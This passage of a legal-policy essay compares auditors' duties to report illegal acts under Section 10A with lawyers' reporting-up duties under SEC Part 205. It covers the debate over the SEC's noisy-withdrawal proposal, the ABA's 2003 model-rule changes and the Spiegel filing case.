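The auditor next decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. Under PCAOB standards, it must find out what happened and, if possible, question managers senior to the people involved. For the contracts, that means questioning the finance chief rather than the sales director, and comparing the contracts with emails, delivery records and payments. If management can't show that nothing illegal happened, the auditor must consult the company's lawyers or other specialists, and do more work if necessary.

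It can be hard to tell an illegal act from a disagreement about accounting. Companies and auditors often argue over when to record a sale, and most of those arguments are honest. DiBianco and Lawrence think that, as Section 10A is worded, the duty begins only when there is some suggestion of impropriety. They worry that the SEC's complaint over KPMG's audits of Xerox would make auditors judge whether managers hold their accounting views in good faith. In Walsh's company, the email asking a customer to "put December on it" makes the distinction easy. Without the email, the auditor would have six late contracts and perhaps a finance chief who insists that the customers agreed by telephone before the new year.

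Auditors generally think lawyers should decide whether something is illegal, so the company usually investigates itself, through its own legal department or an outside firm, and sometimes under the audit committee's supervision. DiBianco and Lawrence note that the SEC prefers outside lawyers with few or no previous ties to management. Companies may prefer their usual firm because it knows the business and can start sooner. The risk is that managers under suspicion will influence the investigation.

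The auditor can guard against a feeble investigation by putting its "pencils down" (stopping work) until the investigation is over, or by continuing the audit but refusing to finish it. Either can make the company late with its accounts. Investors will notice, and the delay may put the company in breach of its loan agreements. Few managers can ignore that, and Part 205 gives lawyers no comparable means of pressuring them.

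To satisfy the auditor, the company may have to share what its lawyers found, and it can then lose the right to keep that material out of court. DiBianco and Lawrence cite decisions on both sides of this question. A New York federal court ruled in 2002 that a company had given up protection for the minutes of a litigation committee by showing them to its auditor, partly because the auditor was a "public watchdog" and didn't share the company's interest in the lawsuit. Passing on the findings orally doesn't solve the problem, because auditors usually write down what they hear.

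If the auditor decides that an illegal act has likely occurred, it must work out the possible effect on the accounts, including fines, penalties and damages. As soon as practicable, it must inform the appropriate level of management and make sure that the audit committee, or the board if there is no committee, is "adequately informed". Managers can tell the committee themselves, but the auditor must be satisfied that they told it enough. PCAOB standards require that the committee receive a description of the act, its circumstances and its effect on the accounts before the auditor issues its opinion.

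The only exception is for an act that is "clearly inconsequential", so the committee should hear about the data sales as well as the contracts. Up to this point, the auditor's duty covers many violations that a securities lawyer could ignore.

### The three conditions for a formal report

The duty becomes much narrower at the next stage. Once the audit committee or board is adequately informed, the auditor must make a formal report to the board if it concludes that all of the following are true:

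- The illegal act has a material effect on the accounts.
- Senior managers haven't taken timely and appropriate action to remedy it, and the board hasn't made them do so.
- The failure to remedy it is reasonably expected to justify a departure from the standard audit report, or the auditor's resignation.

Under the first condition, the auditor considers the harm to the accounts, not to the public. Suppose the likely penalty for the data sales is $300,000 and the company makes $80 million a year. The auditor would probably judge the effect immaterial, even if the company had exposed the movements of millions of people. The PCAOB's *AI 13* works through a similar case, a wilful breach of a legal requirement to keep internal accounting controls. The breach doesn't directly change any figure in the accounts, so the auditor considers the possible fine, which is at most $10,000 and would be immaterial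 to almost any public company.

An illegal payment of a trivial amount may be material if there is a reasonable possibility that it will lead to a large liability or the loss of a major source of revenue. If senior managers were involved, the auditor must also consider whether it can trust what they have said about other matters. But the SEC did not adopt one commenter's suggestion that auditors should report every illegal act to the board, whether or not it is material.

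Because the duty to report applies only to unremedied violations, a company can avoid a formal report by agreeing on a remedy with its auditor. DiBianco and Lawrence list restating old accounts, correcting the current ones, disciplining staff and changing internal procedures as possible remedies, and they advise companies to discuss their plans with the auditor as they go. Walsh's company could move the $9 million into January, dismiss the sales director and tighten its controls over contracts. Investors would then get accurate accounts, but Section 10A wouldn't require anyone to tell the SEC about the attempt to deceive investors.

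That arrangement is reasonable if the main purpose is to get the accounts right. The Federal Register release presents the threat of a report as extra leverage for auditors who want managers to correct illegal acts. The arrangement is less suitable if the purpose is to catch the people responsible, since the sales director could move to another listed company and do it again. Section 10A also doesn't define "timely and appropriate". The auditor, whom the company pays, decides whether the remedy is good enough.

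The requirement concerning the audit report adds little when the accounts are false, because PCAOB standards already forbid a clean opinion if an illegal act has a material effect that the company hasn't properly accounted for or disclosed. The requirement matters more when a company breaks the law and reports the consequences honestly. Suppose the likely fine for the data sales is $30 million, and the company sets that amount aside, explains it in its annual report and keeps selling the data. The accounts are accurate, so the auditor can issue its standard report. The auditor has to report formally to the board only if the continuing violation would justify resignation, which is largely for the auditor to judge.

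An auditor can also resign because a client refuses to put right an illegal act that isn't material to its accounts. Section 10A doesn't require a report in that case. Congress wrote the section to protect investors from false accounts, so a company that breaks other laws without distorting its accounts can fall outside it.

The trigger is also narrow because the duty to make a formal report depends on what the audit firm itself "concludes", whereas Part 205 uses the standard of what a competent lawyer would conclude. A firm that is still making inquiries, or that has convinced itself that a weak remedy is acceptable, hasn't reached the necessary conclusions. The SEC may still be able to show that the firm failed to investigate properly, but it will have to find out about the problem some other way. When it adopted Rule 10A-1, the SEC expected very few notices from companies each year and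 even fewer reports from auditors.

### Monday to Wednesday

Suppose the finance chief persuades the audit committee to leave the $9 million in last year's accounts. The auditor concludes that all three conditions hold. The timetable is then very short:

- **Monday 23 February.** The auditor delivers its formal report to the board.
- **Tuesday 24 February.** The company must notify the SEC that it has received the report, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
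- **Wednesday 25 February.** If the auditor didn't receive a copy by the end of Tuesday, it must send its own report to the SEC.

The periods are business days, so if the board gets the report on a Friday, the company has until Monday and the auditor until Tuesday. The SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant must receive the document within the period, so mailing it by then isn't enough. Commenters asked for five business days instead of one, but the SEC could not lengthen a period set by Congress.

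The one-day deadline is less harsh than it sounds, because the directors must already have known about the illegal act before the auditor could make its formal report, so they have had time to argue and to act. The timetable is weaker before the formal report, when the only limit is "as soon as practicable" and an investigation by outside lawyers could take months.

The company's notice must identify the company and the auditor, give the date the company received the report, and include either a copy of the report or a summary of the illegal act and its possible effect on the accounts. The company may add its own account of the matter. If the auditor reported orally, it sends the SEC its record of what it said.

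The company can send the SEC a summary of the auditor's report instead of the full text, and that summary can understate the problem. For example, the company could describe six backdated contracts by writing that its auditor has "raised a question about the timing of certain sales". Once the auditor has its copy of the notice, Section 10A doesn't oblige it to contact the SEC, even if it disagrees with the summary. The SEC can ask for the full report, but it would first need some reason to doubt the summary. The Federal Register release describes a similar but stricter rule for auditors of stockbrokers, who had to inform the regulator if they didn't receive a copy of the firm's notice or if they disagreed with its contents.

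### Why resigning isn't enough

If the auditor has not received a copy of the notice by the end of Tuesday, Section 10A gives it a choice between resigning and sending its report to the SEC. The next paragraph of Section 10A requires an auditor that resigns to send the report anyway, by the same Wednesday deadline, and the SEC (1996) made this explicit when it proposed Rule 10A-1. DiBianco and Lawrence's summary leaves the impression that the auditor could resign and keep quiet, as does the first provision when read alone.

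When an auditor leaves, the company must also publicly file a form, the 8-K, stating whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, whether the two had disagreed about the accounts, and whether the auditor had told the company that it could no longer trust what managers told the auditor. The company must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with these statements, and file that letter too. According to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the audit office of Congress, SEC staff read these forms partly to find cases where an auditor should have made a 10A report and didn't.

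The forms are useful because the rule about resignation covers only an auditor that has made its formal report to the board and received no copy of a notice. An audit firm that leaves before its inquiries reach a conclusion has no 10A report to send, so the 8-K may be the SEC's best clue that something was wrong.

### Confidentiality and lawsuits

A 10A report isn't public. Rule 10A-1 treats it as an investigative record, exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests for as long as the SEC's other investigative records are. The agency had told Congress that early publication could interfere with an investigation, prejudice a trial, invade someone's privacy or expose a confidential source. The Office of the Chief Accountant passes each report to the enforcement division and other parts of the SEC, and the agency may share it with other authorities.

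Confidentiality doesn't excuse anyone from the ordinary rules on public disclosure. If the auditor of Walsh's company can't give a clean opinion, it has to explain why in its published audit report. The SEC thought 10A reports would make public statements more honest, since a company was unlikely to tell investors something that contradicted a document its regulator had.

Section 10A also protects the audit firm from private lawsuits over any "finding, conclusion, or statement" in a report that goes to the SEC. If the customers really had agreed to the six deals in December, the auditor's report would be mistaken, but neither the company nor its shareholders could sue the auditor over it. The text does not require the auditor to have acted in good faith. One commenter pointed out that the protection might not apply if the company, not the auditor, sent the report in, so the SEC extended the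 protection to a copy of the report that the company submits. Rule 10A-1 has no matching provision for a company that sends only a summary.

Despite Section 10A's protection, the SEC pointed out in 1996, an auditor can still be sued over a failure to report, a careless audit or statements in other documents. The SEC declined a request to extend the protection to what auditors say elsewhere, so a wrong accusation made to a banker or a journalist would not be protected. Once the conditions for a report exist, an auditor is therefore legally safer if it reports, but Section 10A doesn't protect it from losing the client.

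### Penalties for auditors

If an audit firm wilfully fails to send the SEC a report that Section 10A requires, the agency can impose a civil penalty on the firm and on anyone else who caused the failure. That could include a finance chief who talked the auditor out of sending it. Congress had reason to add this power, because under the law as it stood in 1996 the SEC could order an auditor to stop violating the securities laws, or discipline it, but couldn't otherwise fine it in either kind of proceeding.

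The special penalty applies only to the final step, the report to the SEC. If an auditor ignores warning signs or never tells the audit committee, it violates an earlier part of Section 10A, and the SEC must use its other powers. The consequences can still be severe. KPMG paid a $10 million penalty and gave up $9.8 million in fees plus interest to settle the Xerox case. An auditor that wants to keep a client happy is more likely to fail at the earlier stages, by not investigating or not reaching a conclusion, than to write a formal report and then withhold it.

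The table compares the auditor's duty with the lawyer's.

| | Lawyers (Part 205) | Auditors (Section 10A) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Credible evidence that would make it unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to conclude that a material violation is reasonably likely | To investigate: information that any illegal act has or may have occurred. To make a formal report: a material effect on the accounts, no adequate remedy, and a failure that warrants a changed audit report or resignation |
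| **Final recipient** | The board or a committee of directors; the lawyer may tell the SEC in some cases but doesn't have to | The SEC, through the company or, failing that, the auditor |
| **Deadline** | "Forthwith" to the chief legal officer; the company then has a "reasonable time" to respond | "As soon as practicable" to management and the board; after the formal report, one business day for the company and one more for the auditor |
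| **Protection** | No discipline under inconsistent state rules for good-faith compliance; no investor lawsuits under Part 205 | No private lawsuits over the contents of a report to the SEC; the report is confidential |
| **Sanction** | SEC penalties, censure, or a temporary or permanent bar from practising before the SEC | Civil penalties for wilfully failing to send the SEC a required report; the SEC's general powers for failures at earlier stages |

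## The case for keeping lawyers' reports inside the company

If a company doesn't act on an auditor's warnings, the auditor has to make sure the SEC finds out, but a lawyer in the same position can stop at the board. The SEC's draft rules of November 2002 would have removed much of that difference by making some lawyers resign and tell the agency they had done so. The SEC conceded that section 307 didn't explicitly require this "noisy withdrawal", but thought reporting up would work better with it. Most of the lawyers who commented disagreed, and their objections largely explain why the duty still ends at the board.

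### What the SEC proposed

Noisy withdrawal would have begun where reporting up ended. The lawyer must already have reported evidence of a material violation and received no appropriate response within a reasonable time. The lawyer must also reasonably believe that the violation was continuing or about to happen, and that it was likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. Under the text that the SEC reprinted in January 2003, an outside lawyer then had to do three things:

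- Resign immediately, telling the company that the reason was "professional considerations".
- Notify the SEC of the resignation in writing within one business day, giving the same reason.
- Promptly disaffirm, meaning disown, anything in the company's SEC filings that the lawyer had helped prepare and reasonably believed was or might be materially false or misleading.

Suppose Walsh's company also has an outside securities lawyer, Reyes, who has taken the six backdated contracts to the audit committee without result. From his notice, the SEC would have learned only that he had left for professional reasons and, once the annual report was out, that he disavowed part of it. The notice wouldn't have mentioned the contracts or the $9 million.

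In-house lawyers wouldn't have had to resign. The legal-ethics specialist Roy Simon explained in *Proposed SEC Standards* (2003) that resignation was too heavy a burden for someone who would lose a job and not just a client. Walsh would have had to tell the SEC within one business day that she intended to disaffirm something, and then do so promptly. The draft seems to have left a gap, because it covered only material the company had already filed or submitted. In the weeks before the annual report was filed, Reyes would have had to resign and notify the SEC, while Walsh might have had nothing to disaffirm.

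If the violation was over, both lawyers could have taken the same steps but didn't have to. But the American Bar Association (2002) pointed out that an old filing can count as a continuing violation if it still affects the share price, so false accounts from last year might well have made those steps mandatory.

The draft also addressed quiet resignations by requiring the chief legal officer to tell any replacement that the previous lawyer had left for professional considerations. A lawyer who had reported to a qualified legal compliance committee would have been exempt from noisy withdrawal. But if the company then ignored the committee's instructions, each committee member would have had to notify the SEC.

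The vast majority of commenters asked the SEC to wait, and in January 2003 it left noisy withdrawal out of the final rules. It kept the proposal open for comment and published an alternative that didn't require the lawyer to contact the SEC. Under it, Reyes would have resigned and told the company in writing that he was leaving for professional considerations. Walsh would have stopped work on anything connected with the violation and told the company in writing that its response was inadequate. The company would then have had two business days to disclose the notice and the circumstances behind it in a public filing. If it didn't, either lawyer could have told the SEC.

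The alternative set a higher threshold. The lawyer had to conclude that there was "substantial evidence" of a violation that was under way or imminent, so past violations didn't count. The SEC also asked whether a company should be able to keep the notice private if independent directors, advised by a lawyer with no part in the matter, decided that the departing lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since corrected the problem.

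The comment period closed on 7 April 2003, and the SEC adopted neither version. It is unclear whether the SEC ever formally withdrew them. In June 2025 it withdrew 14 unadopted proposals, but its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* doesn't list the file number for noisy withdrawal. A summary by the law firm Weil, *SEC Withdraws Rule 14a-8 and Other Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), dates all 14 to 2022 and 2023. The uncertainty matters little in practice, because the SEC would almost certainly have to ask for new comments before adopting a proposal more than 20 years old.

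### Whether clients would stop confiding

The bar's main objection was that clients would tell their lawyers less. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York (2003) expected companies to treat their lawyer as a potential adversary, "one to be given as little information as possible". An insurer of law firms predicted that clients would keep lawyers out of meetings where evidence of a violation might come up. The Federal Bar Council (2002), a group of lawyers who practise in the federal courts in and around New York, thought officers would hire their own lawyers, whom the SEC's rules wouldn't cover, at shareholders' expense.

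These predictions matter because securities law depends heavily on companies asking for advice before they act. A finance chief who asks a lawyer in January whether a sale belongs in December can still get the accounts right, whereas an SEC investigation usually comes after investors have lost money. *Comments of the Corporation, Finance and Securities Law Section*, by that section of the D.C. Bar, quotes local ethics rules saying that almost all clients follow the advice they get. If finance chiefs stopped asking, the SEC would lose a great deal of ordinary compliance in exchange for an occasional resignation notice.

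The best reply is that executives never had much confidentiality to lose. Walsh works for the company, so if the sales director confesses to her, she may have to tell the board, and the bar accepted that. A dishonest executive therefore has good reason to avoid her even without noisy withdrawal.

The same reply applies to internal investigations. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York argued that employees talk freely to the company's investigators because they expect privilege to keep their words inside the company. But it also described the standard warning investigators give first, that the privilege belongs to the company and only the company can waive it. Employees who understand the warning know that their words may reach the government.

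Noisy withdrawal would have created new worries mainly for directors, and for executives who trust the board to keep a secret. Some of these people are honest and face a difficult question about what to disclose, and the bar's argument is most persuasive in their case. The Federal Bar Council noted that the SEC itself had mentioned "reduced consultations with an issuer's attorneys" as a possible result of its draft.

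### The evidence on candour

Hardly anyone has measured the effect. Moser and Keller, who opposed both versions, wrote that "no one can prove empirically" that the harm would occur, and said they were relying on their experience as lawyers.

The New York association cited *Swidler & Berlin v. United States*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision, which reasoned that without the privilege, clients might never say the things it keeps out of court. But the Court acknowledged in a footnote that the research was limited. Clients in the three studies it cited were often uninformed or mistaken about the privilege, although many clients and lawyers believed that it encouraged openness. One study suggested that limited exceptions might not discourage people from talking.

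This research gives the bar only limited support. It relies on surveys of people's beliefs, and people may be poor judges of what they would tell a lawyer under a different rule. Clients who don't know the current rule can't be relying on its exact limits. But a listed company has in-house lawyers who can explain any new exception to its executives, so it would probably notice a change that an ordinary client would miss.

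State rules offer a more direct test. Most states already permitted disclosure much as Part 205 does, and a few went further. Virginia requires a lawyer to act on a client's stated intention to commit a crime. New Jersey requires lawyers to tell the authorities about a planned fraud that is likely to cause someone substantial financial injury. If such rules drove clients away, lawyers in those states should have been able to describe the effect, but the SEC had seen no sign of it, and Moser and Keller don't give an example.

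That is the best evidence against the bar, but it's still weak. Nobody seems to have compared what companies told their lawyers before and after a state changed its rule, and the comparison would be hard because researchers can't easily count the questions clients didn't ask. Most states only permit disclosure, and if lawyers seldom disclose, clients may never have had reason to worry. The record suggests that permitting disclosure does little harm, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of requiring it.

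Moser and Keller argue that, with so little known, those who want to change the relationship should have to prove their case. They add that noisy withdrawals would be rare, but the rule's existence would make every client more careful. The SEC agreed that withdrawals would be rare, and in its Paperwork Reduction Act analysis it guessed that all issuers together would make 10 disclosures a year, at a total cost of $15,000.

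But if a rule can influence clients who never trigger it, that influence could also be good. An audit committee that knows Reyes will have to notify the SEC has a strong reason to correct the $9 million first. Moser and Keller count the rule's effect on these clients' candour but leave out its effect on their directors' willingness to obey the law. Neither effect would appear in a count of withdrawals, so the small number of expected cases doesn't favour either side.

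### Persuasion and the board's judgment

Lawyers also argued that they do more good by staying, because a lawyer who resigns can no longer persuade the client, and the board may be acting in good faith. Both the ABA and Moser and Keller quoted the SEC's own statement in the 1981 Carter and Johnson case that premature resignation usually helps neither the client nor the enforcement of the securities laws.

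But under the proposal, Reyes would have had to resign only after he had gone to the chief legal officer and the audit committee, given them a reasonable time to respond, and failed to persuade them. A duty to notify the SEC could also have made him more persuasive before then, because he could have said that the law gave him no choice. A lawyer who is only permitted to report has to threaten a client who pays him.

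Moser and Keller think permission to report outside the company already gives lawyers enough leverage, and they cite the case of the Mexican broadcaster TV Azteca. In late 2003 the law firm Akin Gump told the broadcaster's directors that it had withdrawn because the chief executive and general counsel had decided not to disclose certain transactions. The firm believed US securities law required their disclosure, and it reserved the right to tell the SEC that it had left. According to Moser and Keller, the independent directors then agreed to investigate. The case shows that permission can work when a firm is willing to give up the client. It also shows how much the threat of telling an outsider can add to a report to the board.

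A related objection is that directors should decide what to tell investors, not lawyers. Moser and Keller describe a company that expects to lose a major customer. Its lawyer thinks investors should know, but the independent directors decide to wait because the company may win the customer back or find another, and a premature announcement would do lasting damage. If the lawyer has to resign and notify the SEC whenever the directors disagree, the lawyer's view of what is important to investors will replace theirs.

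The example is a good one because judgments about what a company must disclose are often close. But directors have no authority to choose an unlawful course, so the objection applies only when the answer is uncertain. In such cases, directors already have some room under the definition of an appropriate response, and more under its colorable-defense provision. With the six contracts, the directors aren't making a business judgment that Reyes should respect.

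Moser and Keller also predict that some lawyers will avoid asking hard questions if finding a possible violation may force them to give up a client. This prediction is harder to answer because it depends on lawyers' own incentives, not on what clients know about confidentiality. Part 205 makes the problem worse because it doesn't clearly require lawyers to follow up warning signs. Extending the rule to lawyers who recklessly ignore such signs, as Cramton and colleagues recommend, would reduce the temptation, but the SEC would have to prove recklessness in each case.

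### The cost of a mistaken signal

Reyes might be wrong. Perhaps the customers did agree to the six purchases by telephone in December, and he didn't believe the people who told him so. The ABA warned that notice of a resignation would promptly set off an SEC investigation and perhaps lawsuits, whether or not the lawyer was right. Moser and Keller feared that a board might publish damaging information just to stop its lawyer from leaving, even if it had good reason to think it could keep that information private.

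The danger was greater under the January alternative, because investors would have been told as well as the SEC. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York expected investors to "sell now, ask questions later". It thought the exception for independent directors was useless, because no lawyer could examine a complex transaction in two business days. The SEC's own investigations of Enron, Tyco and Qwest had taken far longer. If such announcements became common, investors might instead ignore them.

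These are good reasons to reject public disclosure, but they support the original proposal. As the association acknowledged, that proposal required notice only to the SEC, so the company would have had a chance to explain itself before investors heard anything. A regulator that receives a mistaken notice can ask some questions and close the file. The company would still spend time and money on lawyers, but shareholders need not lose nearly as much as they would in a panic.

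A higher trigger would also reduce mistakes. The ABA wanted lawyers to act only if they actually knew of a continuing or imminent violation, and the D.C. Bar's Corporation, Finance and Securities Law Section wanted them to be "reasonably certain". The section also objected to making lawyers disown anything that "may be" misleading. A lawyer can seldom rule that out, so a cautious one would have had to disown nearly every document he had worked on. But a higher trigger would also leave more frauds unreported, because a lawyer who has to be certain can nearly always find a reason to doubt.

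Other objections were about the drafting. Lawyers disagreed about whether someone who resigned had to give up all work for the company or only work related to the violation. The New York association read the alternative as covering all work, and imagined a lawyer abandoning a patent case that had nothing to do with the accounts. Simon thought it covered only related matters. The D.C. section warned that new violations would become more likely if, for example, a banking lawyer who doubted the company's response to a securities problem had to stop advising it on banking rules. The SEC's request for comments asked which reading people preferred, and the SEC could have settled the question in a sentence.

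The privilege problem was harder to fix. Under the draft, notice to the SEC didn't breach attorney-client privilege, but the American Bar Association replied that the SEC couldn't decide such questions for the courts. A bare notice that Reyes has resigned reveals nothing the client told him, so most of the risk came from disowning particular statements. The D.C. section suggested at least letting lawyers disown a whole document without identifying the part they doubted.

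### Whether Congress authorised it

The bar could quote the sponsors of section 307. During the Senate debate, Paul Sarbanes, the chairman of the banking committee, asked John Edwards whether a lawyer would only have to report to higher levels within the company. Edwards answered that there was "no obligation to report anything outside the client". Michael Oxley, the law's other namesake, said in 2004 that the SEC had clearly gone beyond what Congress intended.

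The New York association added that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and that Congress doesn't grant a power by staying silent.

Thomas Hazen, a securities-law scholar whom Moser and Keller quote, answered that the critics had mistaken a minimum for a maximum. Section 307 requires "minimum standards", and reporting up is only one of them. Edwards was describing what the amendment itself would require of lawyers, and his answer doesn't exclude further rules. Oxley spoke more than a year after Congress voted, so his view carries little legal weight.

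Hazen's reading of the words is better, but Moser and Keller are right that a court might have disagreed. The senators had promoted the amendment partly by promising that reports would stay inside the company. The SEC would probably have a harder time in court today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

The bar's other constitutional argument was that lawyers are regulated by the states, through each state's highest court. The states' chief justices were among those who objected to noisy withdrawal. Lawyers feared that if they obeyed a federal rule that turned out to be invalid, clients could sue them or state authorities could discipline them. Foreign lawyers said noisy withdrawal would make them break the law in their own countries.

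When Congress told the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers' conduct, it had already rejected the idea that only the states should regulate it. Noisy withdrawal was also closer to state rules than the bar's letters suggest. New York's code, according to Simon, let a lawyer withdraw an opinion that others were still relying on if the opinion was based on materially inaccurate information or was helping a client commit a crime or fraud. The lawyer couldn't say why, but the withdrawal would raise "a bright yellow flag". The ABA's letter quoted its own commentary, which said that a lawyer who discovers that he has been assisting a fraud must withdraw, and may sometimes have to give notice of the withdrawal and disaffirm documents. The SEC wanted to apply a similar idea on weaker evidence, and to violations in which the client hadn't used the lawyer's services.

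The New York association also objected to the SEC regulating these lawyers at all, since the agency prosecutes their clients. A lawyer defending a company against the SEC might have had to resign and disown the filing the SEC was challenging. The D.C. section thought this would violate the client's constitutional rights, and noted that it would achieve little because the SEC's enforcement staff would already be investigating. This is a convincing argument for exempting defence lawyers, but not for exempting Reyes, who helped write the annual report and isn't defending anyone.

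### The ABA's compromise

The ABA had asked the SEC to wait while the ABA reviewed its model rules. The ABA changed two of them in August 2003, four months after the comment period on noisy withdrawal closed. Its governing body had rejected a similar change only two years earlier, so the threat of a federal rule probably helped the changes pass. Moser and Keller then cited the changes as a reason for the SEC to hold off.

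Under the amended Model Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, a lawyer may reveal a client's information to prevent a crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause substantial injury to someone else's finances or property. The lawyer may also reveal it afterwards to prevent, reduce or repair the injury. In both cases the client must have used the lawyer's services for the crime or fraud. Part 205 allows disclosure more readily, because the injury only has to be likely and, if the aim is prevention, the client needn't have used the lawyer's services.

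Model Rule 1.13 covers lawyers whose client is a company or other organisation. Before 2003, it listed going to the board as one of several steps a lawyer might take. Now a lawyer who knows that someone in the company is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must take the matter to a higher authority, and to the board if the circumstances warrant. The only exception is when the lawyer reasonably believes that the company's best interests don't require it.

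If the board insists on a clear violation of law, or fails to deal with one, the lawyer may disclose it outside the company, even where Rule 1.6 would forbid doing so. The lawyer must reasonably believe that the violation is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially, and may reveal only what is necessary to prevent that injury. Lawyers hired to investigate an alleged violation, or to defend the company against the allegation, don't have this permission. A lawyer who is fired for reporting, or who resigns over the matter, must make sure the board knows about the firing or resignation.

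The two rules protect different people. Rule 1.13 allows disclosure to protect the company, so it fits cases where executives are looting it. Backdated contracts mainly hurt investors who buy shares at an inflated price, though the company will suffer too when the truth comes out. Reyes could more easily rely on Rule 1.6 because he worked on the annual report that contains the false figure. Each rule takes effect in a state only if that state adopts it, and states can change the wording.

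Both rules only permit disclosure, but the ABA's Model Rule 4.1 can turn that permission into a duty. Under Rule 4.1, a lawyer must disclose an important fact if doing so is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless Rule 1.6 prohibits the disclosure. That exception narrowed when Rule 1.6 began to permit disclosure of financial frauds, so a lawyer who can't avoid assisting the fraud in any other way may now have to speak. Usually, though, Reyes could avoid it by resigning, and he could then decide for himself whether to tell anyone why.

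## The case for requiring reports to reach the regulator

If Reyes resigns and keeps the reason to himself, the audit committee can hire another lawyer and file the annual report with the $9 million still in it. Susan Koniak, Roger Cramton and George Cohen made this problem central to their case for noisy withdrawal in a December 2002 letter to the SEC, which other academics endorsed. They wrote that a fraudulent company can go on cheating investors until the next lawyer has to leave quietly, and that the process then starts again.

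Reporting up works when the directors didn't know about the wrongdoing and want to stop it. It fails when they approve of it or don't want to fight the chief executive. The professors expected the threat of outside notice to work on these boards, and found it hard to imagine a board that would accept such notice rather than obey the law. But they assumed that directors fear the SEC more than they fear the truth coming out, which may not hold when directors expect the truth to ruin the company.

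Cramton and colleagues also argue that a lawyer who goes to the SEC doesn't betray anyone's confidence, because privilege and confidentiality belong to the company and not to its managers or directors. New managers can waive both, and a bankruptcy trustee can waive the privilege over the old directors' objections. Lawyers may already reveal a client's confidences to defend themselves against an accusation or to collect an unpaid fee. It's hard to see why a fraud on the shareholders shouldn't justify disclosure too.

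This argument has a gap. The sales director has no right to Reyes's silence, but a company makes decisions through its board, so the directors normally do speak for the client. The professors therefore need to add that directors lose that authority when they use the company to break the law. That is convincing when the illegality is clear but less so when it is doubtful, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before a lawyer goes outside the company.

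### An easier trigger inside, a stricter one outside

The letter to the SEC proposed two levels of evidence. A lawyer would have to report up on "credible evidence", meaning information that a prudent and competent lawyer would consider probable cause to suspect a material violation. Probable cause, the standard American police must meet to make an arrest, can fall well short of a 50% chance.

To notify the SEC, the lawyer would need "credible and substantial evidence", enough to make a violation more likely than not. The violation would also have to be under way or likely, and be causing or likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The professors thought "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard that courts use in some civil cases, would be too much to require.

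Under this scheme, the six contracts with the same date would be enough to require Reyes to report to the chief legal officer. The email asking a customer to "put December on it" would probably lead him to conclude that a violation was more likely than not. If the audit committee then refused to act, he would have to notify the SEC. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for notifying the SEC, because a mistaken notice may start an investigation, whereas a mistaken report to the directors takes up some of their time.

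The SEC's draft was already graduated in this way, and the professors supported that. They objected to its repeated use of "reasonably believes". In criminal law, someone who kills in self-defence must actually have believed that his life was in danger, and the belief must have been reasonable. The law requires both in order to discourage killing. A reporting rule is supposed to encourage reports, so the professors wanted a single test based on what a competent lawyer would conclude. They would have kept the two-part test only for lawyers who want to bypass the chief legal officer and go straight to the board, since some might be too eager to do that.

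They separated duties from permissions in a similar way. A lawyer would have to act if a prudent lawyer *would* conclude that the evidence was strong enough, but would be allowed to disclose a past violation if a prudent lawyer *could* reach that conclusion. The looser standard protects a lawyer who discloses when others might have stayed silent.

Their stricter definition was imperfectly drafted. It requires it to be more likely than not that a violation "may have occurred", and almost any reasonable suspicion meets that standard. Read literally, the stricter test is nearly as easy to meet as the looser one. They plainly meant that the violation itself had to be probable, because they rejected "more likely than not" as too demanding for internal reports.

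They also expected notices to be rare, partly because they thought many or most large companies would set up qualified legal compliance committees. However, few companies seem to have done so at first.

### The Spiegel case

The professors' best example is Spiegel, which sold clothes and furnishings by catalogue and owned the Eddie Bauer shops. Michael Otto and his family in Hamburg held all of its voting shares and about 90% of its equity, and the public held the rest. After the SEC sued the company in March 2003, a federal court appointed Stephen Crimmins, a Washington lawyer, to examine its finances. His report, which Spiegel released with its *Form 8-K* (2003), describes what the company's lawyers advised and how the company responded.

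Spiegel had raised its sales by lending to customers who often couldn't get credit elsewhere. When the economy weakened, many of them stopped paying, and by the end of 2001 the company had breached all four conditions of its bank loans. Its auditor, KPMG, said it would have to attach a "going concern" opinion to the accounts, a public warning of substantial doubt that the company could survive another year. Spiegel's directors feared that suppliers would then refuse to ship goods on credit, which could bankrupt it.

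Spiegel didn't file its annual report, which was due on 15 April 2002 after an extension. Four days later it put out a press release that left out KPMG's warning. Its outside law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, had advised it to reveal that a dispute over its credit-card debts could cost it up to $40 million a month in cash, but in the release Spiegel put the figure at about $20 million.

Over the next six weeks the lawyers' warnings went all the way up:

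- **15 May.** Kirkland advised the general counsel, Robert Sorensen, that the SEC could sue the company, its directors and its controlling shareholder. The SEC might treat the failure to file as fraud, and criminal prosecution was possible.
- **17 May.** Spiegel promised the Nasdaq stock exchange that it would file by 28 May, with or without a deal with its banks. On the 28th a note came from Otto and a fellow director telling it not to.
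- **29 May.** Sorensen gave the chairman of the audit committee his opinion that the law required Spiegel to file. Martin Zaepfel, the chief executive, wrote to the same man that he and Otto preferred to lose the Nasdaq listing, "even though we know that we are not complying with the law".
- **30 May.** Zaepfel changed his mind after an emotional meeting with his American managers, one of whom had apparently brought a newspaper photograph of another company's executives under arrest. He and the finance chief faxed Otto to recommend filing "under any circumstances".

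On 31 May the audit committee met in Hamburg. The two members present were a current and a former executive of Otto's private company. They telephoned Carter Emerson, a Kirkland partner, who recalled telling them in heated terms that it was illegal not to file and that Spiegel would have no defence. Urs Aschenbrenner, a partner at White & Case who represented Otto's interests, sat with the committee and challenged the advice. Earlier that day he had written to colleagues in New York that "by not filing we are in constant violation of the SEC rules". The committee recommended waiting. Otto and one committee member, who made up a majority of the small group that could act for the full board, signed a matching resolution the same day.

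Kirkland had now taken the matter as high as it could go. Cramton and colleagues conclude that if Part 205 had been in force, the firm would have fully complied with it up to that point.

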